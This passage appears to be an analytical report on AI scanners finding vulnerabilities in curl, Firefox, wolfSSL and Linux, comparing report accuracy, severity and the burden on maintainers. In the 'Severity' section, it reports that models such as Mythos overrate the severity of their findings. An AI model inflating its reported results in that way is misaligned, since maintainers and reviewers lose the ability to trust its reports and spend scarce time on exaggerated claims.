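Stenberg has suggested tracking the median age of newly reported flaws as a better way to tell when curl is running out of them. Once searchers have found most of the old flaws, new reports should mainly concern recent mistakes and the median age should fall sharply, but it hadn't by late June.

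### Anthropic's November scan

In November 2026 the curl team reviewed a much longer list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a tool Anthropic uses on open-source projects. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and rejected one as wrong.

Only 11% of the 45 claims were vulnerabilities, compared with 15% to 16% of the reports that people sent in the spring. But 41 of the claims (91%) pointed to a real problem, compared with about 15% of the ZeroPath and AISLE issues a year before. Those older lists contained more real problems in total, roughly 120 against 41.

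The table applies the same measures to the other searches of curl.

| Search | Items reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 | no separate count | about 15% |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, about 20 bugs | 1 | about 22 of 25 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | all but "a few" |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | no count published |
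| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 41 |

The Trail of Bits result comes from an engineer who spent a week on curl. In his email of 12 June, Stenberg counts unclear documentation among the real problems. The figure of 22 out of 25 for Mythos assumes that nearly all of the twenty or so ordinary bugs were real. If they were, the scan that Stenberg found disappointing in May did about as well on this measure as the November one (88% against 91%). The biggest change came between autumn 2025 and May 2026.

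Even that change is probably smaller than it looks. In 2025 the team counted only the problems it confirmed and fixed, leaving out real but trivial ones, whereas the November figure includes every real bug. Filtering also affects the success rate. Rogers passed on hundreds of suspicions, but any tool can raise its rate by reporting only the best-supported ones, so the same model could score 15% with one filter and much higher with another.

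Other differences put the newer tools at a disadvantage. By November, a year of scanning had removed many of the easy bugs. The team had also become stricter about what it counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so a few of the 36 ordinary bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier. If five of them had received one, the share of vulnerabilities would have been 22% instead of 11%.

### Firefox, wolfSSL and Linux

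AI models found far more flaws in Firefox than the single one found in the curl scan. Mozilla, which makes the browser, credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding 22 vulnerabilities early in 2026, then credited Mythos Preview with 271. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined. SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla also said elite human researchers could have found everything Mythos did. That may be true, but they hadn't, and an attacker with a similar model could have found the same bugs.

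The increase from 22 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to 271 found by Mythos is some of the best evidence that a newer model found many more flaws in the same program. Opus 4.6 searched first and presumably found some of the easier flaws, which should have made the search harder for Mythos. However, the increase doesn't mean that Mythos was twelve times as good, because the two searches may have differed greatly in cost, in the software around the model and in how much of Firefox they covered.

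Firefox and curl are also less contradictory than they seem, because Firefox has at least 100 times as much code. If Mythos found flaws at the same rate per line in both, 271 in Firefox would correspond to at most about 2.7 in curl. When the expected number is λ, the chance of finding no more than one is

$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

For λ = 2.7 this is about 25%, so the curl result could be partly bad luck. This is only a rough check, because flaws aren't spread evenly over code and Mozilla searched more than once. Still, people on both sides had treated a large difference in the amount of code as a difference in what the model could do.

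wolfSSL is closer to curl in kind. It is a library for encrypted connections, also written in C, and curl can use it. Anthropic's public dashboard lists 13 published CVEs that its models found in wolfSSL, one rated critical and five high. The critical flaw let an attacker forge certificates, which could make a fake banking site look genuine. This supports the view that curl is unusually well kept, since other mature libraries of the same type had much worse flaws waiting.

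Erik Cabetas of Include Security, however, told SecurityWeek that several organisations with access to Mythos had seen results like curl's. These organisations may have been less inclined than Mozilla to announce their results, and companies with many serious flaws also have reasons to keep quiet. Published successes are therefore a poor guide to what a typical project should expect. Curl probably has unusually few serious flaws, but the records from June to October show that having many small ones is not unusual.

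### Severity

Most of the flaws that AI tools found in curl were minor. Of the 18 fixed in June, 14 were of low severity and four were of medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. As of May, nobody had publicly reported an attack that used any of the 188 vulnerabilities curl had ever published.

As far as Stenberg knew, many of the bugs in the November scan had never affected a user. A vulnerability is still a concern in that case, because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that ordinary users never meet. But fixing the 36 findings that the team decided were not security problems takes a developer's time, and although it improves the code, hardly anyone will notice.

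On 15 September the curl team received a report, made with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, of a flaw it rated high severity, the first at that level since October 2023. The team brought the October release forward by a few weeks because of it. AISLE, ZeroPath, Codex Security, Mythos and many independent researchers had already searched curl by then, so a year of mostly trivial findings wasn't proof that only trivial flaws remained.

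Models also tend to overrate the severity of what they find. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical in open-source software. They judged 1,587 to be real but kept the high or critical rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Stenberg has noticed the same tendency in reports to curl, though he adds that human reporters do it too.

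### The maintainers' workload

Even when a vulnerability report is correct, someone has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code and write a public explanation. AI has made one step easier, because most reports now come with a program that demonstrates the problem. But Stenberg wrote in April that very few reporters help with the fix and that their AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines.

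Counts of flaws found don't include the time spent handling these reports. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on them. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The June release contained fewer new features than the team wanted for the same reason.

The July pause worked well for the team. Its members went back to reviewing new features, and no emergency arose, although Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited. None of the companies that use curl for free bought a support contract to get help during the month. The team was still overloaded, so on 26 October it began handling minor flaws in public, keeping secrecy only for serious ones.

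Curl at least has people who work on it full time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that maintainers of smaller projects feared becoming the next target.

Anthropic's dashboard shows the same bottleneck on a larger scale. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, some without an outside review. It knew of fixes for 629, or about 12% of those reported. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) put the May figure at 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. Although the share with a known fix doubled between May and November, the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. eWeek reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports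 more slowly.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's figure with the 91% of curl findings that pointed to a real problem than with curl's 11%, because it includes real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those exposed only by attacks the program was never meant to withstand. Anthropic chose the firms, and it says the number of fixes is a more reliable measure.

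Better instructions can prevent some of the unwanted reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, gave its scanners a written description of what each program is supposed to protect and against whom. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* says this cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth and let maintainers skip findings that fell outside the description. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported in curl were documented behaviour, so a similar description might have kept them from reaching the team. If so, the fault lies partly in the instructions and not only in the model.

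### The missing experiment

None of these records shows how much a newer model improves an audit when everything else stays the same. To measure that, researchers would run an older and a newer model several times each on the same version of a program, with the same scaffold and budget. They would rewrite all the reports in one style, shuffle them and have the program's maintainers judge them without knowing which model produced each one. The code would have to be current, because the newer model's training data might include flaws that the project had already published.

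Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The CyberGym comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current code came close, but it covered only crashes that a program could detect. Mozilla had its own developers judge the findings of two successive models, but it did not keep the rest of the search the same.

The closest comparison on curl itself was between complete products. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and had sent 29 reports by the next day. Six became CVEs, all of low severity, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, replied that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux.

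The comparison has several strengths. Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began, and the curl team decided which reports counted. AISLE had also searched curl several times before, so its success wasn't just the result of running a new tool for the first time. But AISLE sells the winning product, the judges knew whose reports they were reading, and Fort doesn't give the cost or the models used. The result suggests that the system around a model still matters a great deal, though it can't show whether AISLE would have done better or worse with an older model.

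An empty list was also weaker evidence of secure code than it seemed. Three weeks later, the report made with Anthropic's own scanner described the most serious curl flaw in nearly three years. Unless developers had just introduced that flaw, it was in the code when both lists were empty.

A proper experiment would need more than one program the size of curl. Suppose the older model finds 6 vulnerabilities and the newer one finds 12, with 4 in common. Then the older model alone found 2, and the newer model alone found 8. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. If three programs each gave the same result, the combined split would be 6 to 24, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 times.

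Judging the reports would be the expensive part. If 11% of them were vulnerabilities, as in November, those 18 findings per program would come with about 145 other reports. At the lowest of Stenberg's 2025 estimates, three people spending half an hour each on a report, maintainers would need roughly 245 working hours per program. These maintainers had recently closed their inbox for a month, so the researchers would probably have to pay them, as METR paid the maintainers who reviewed its patches.
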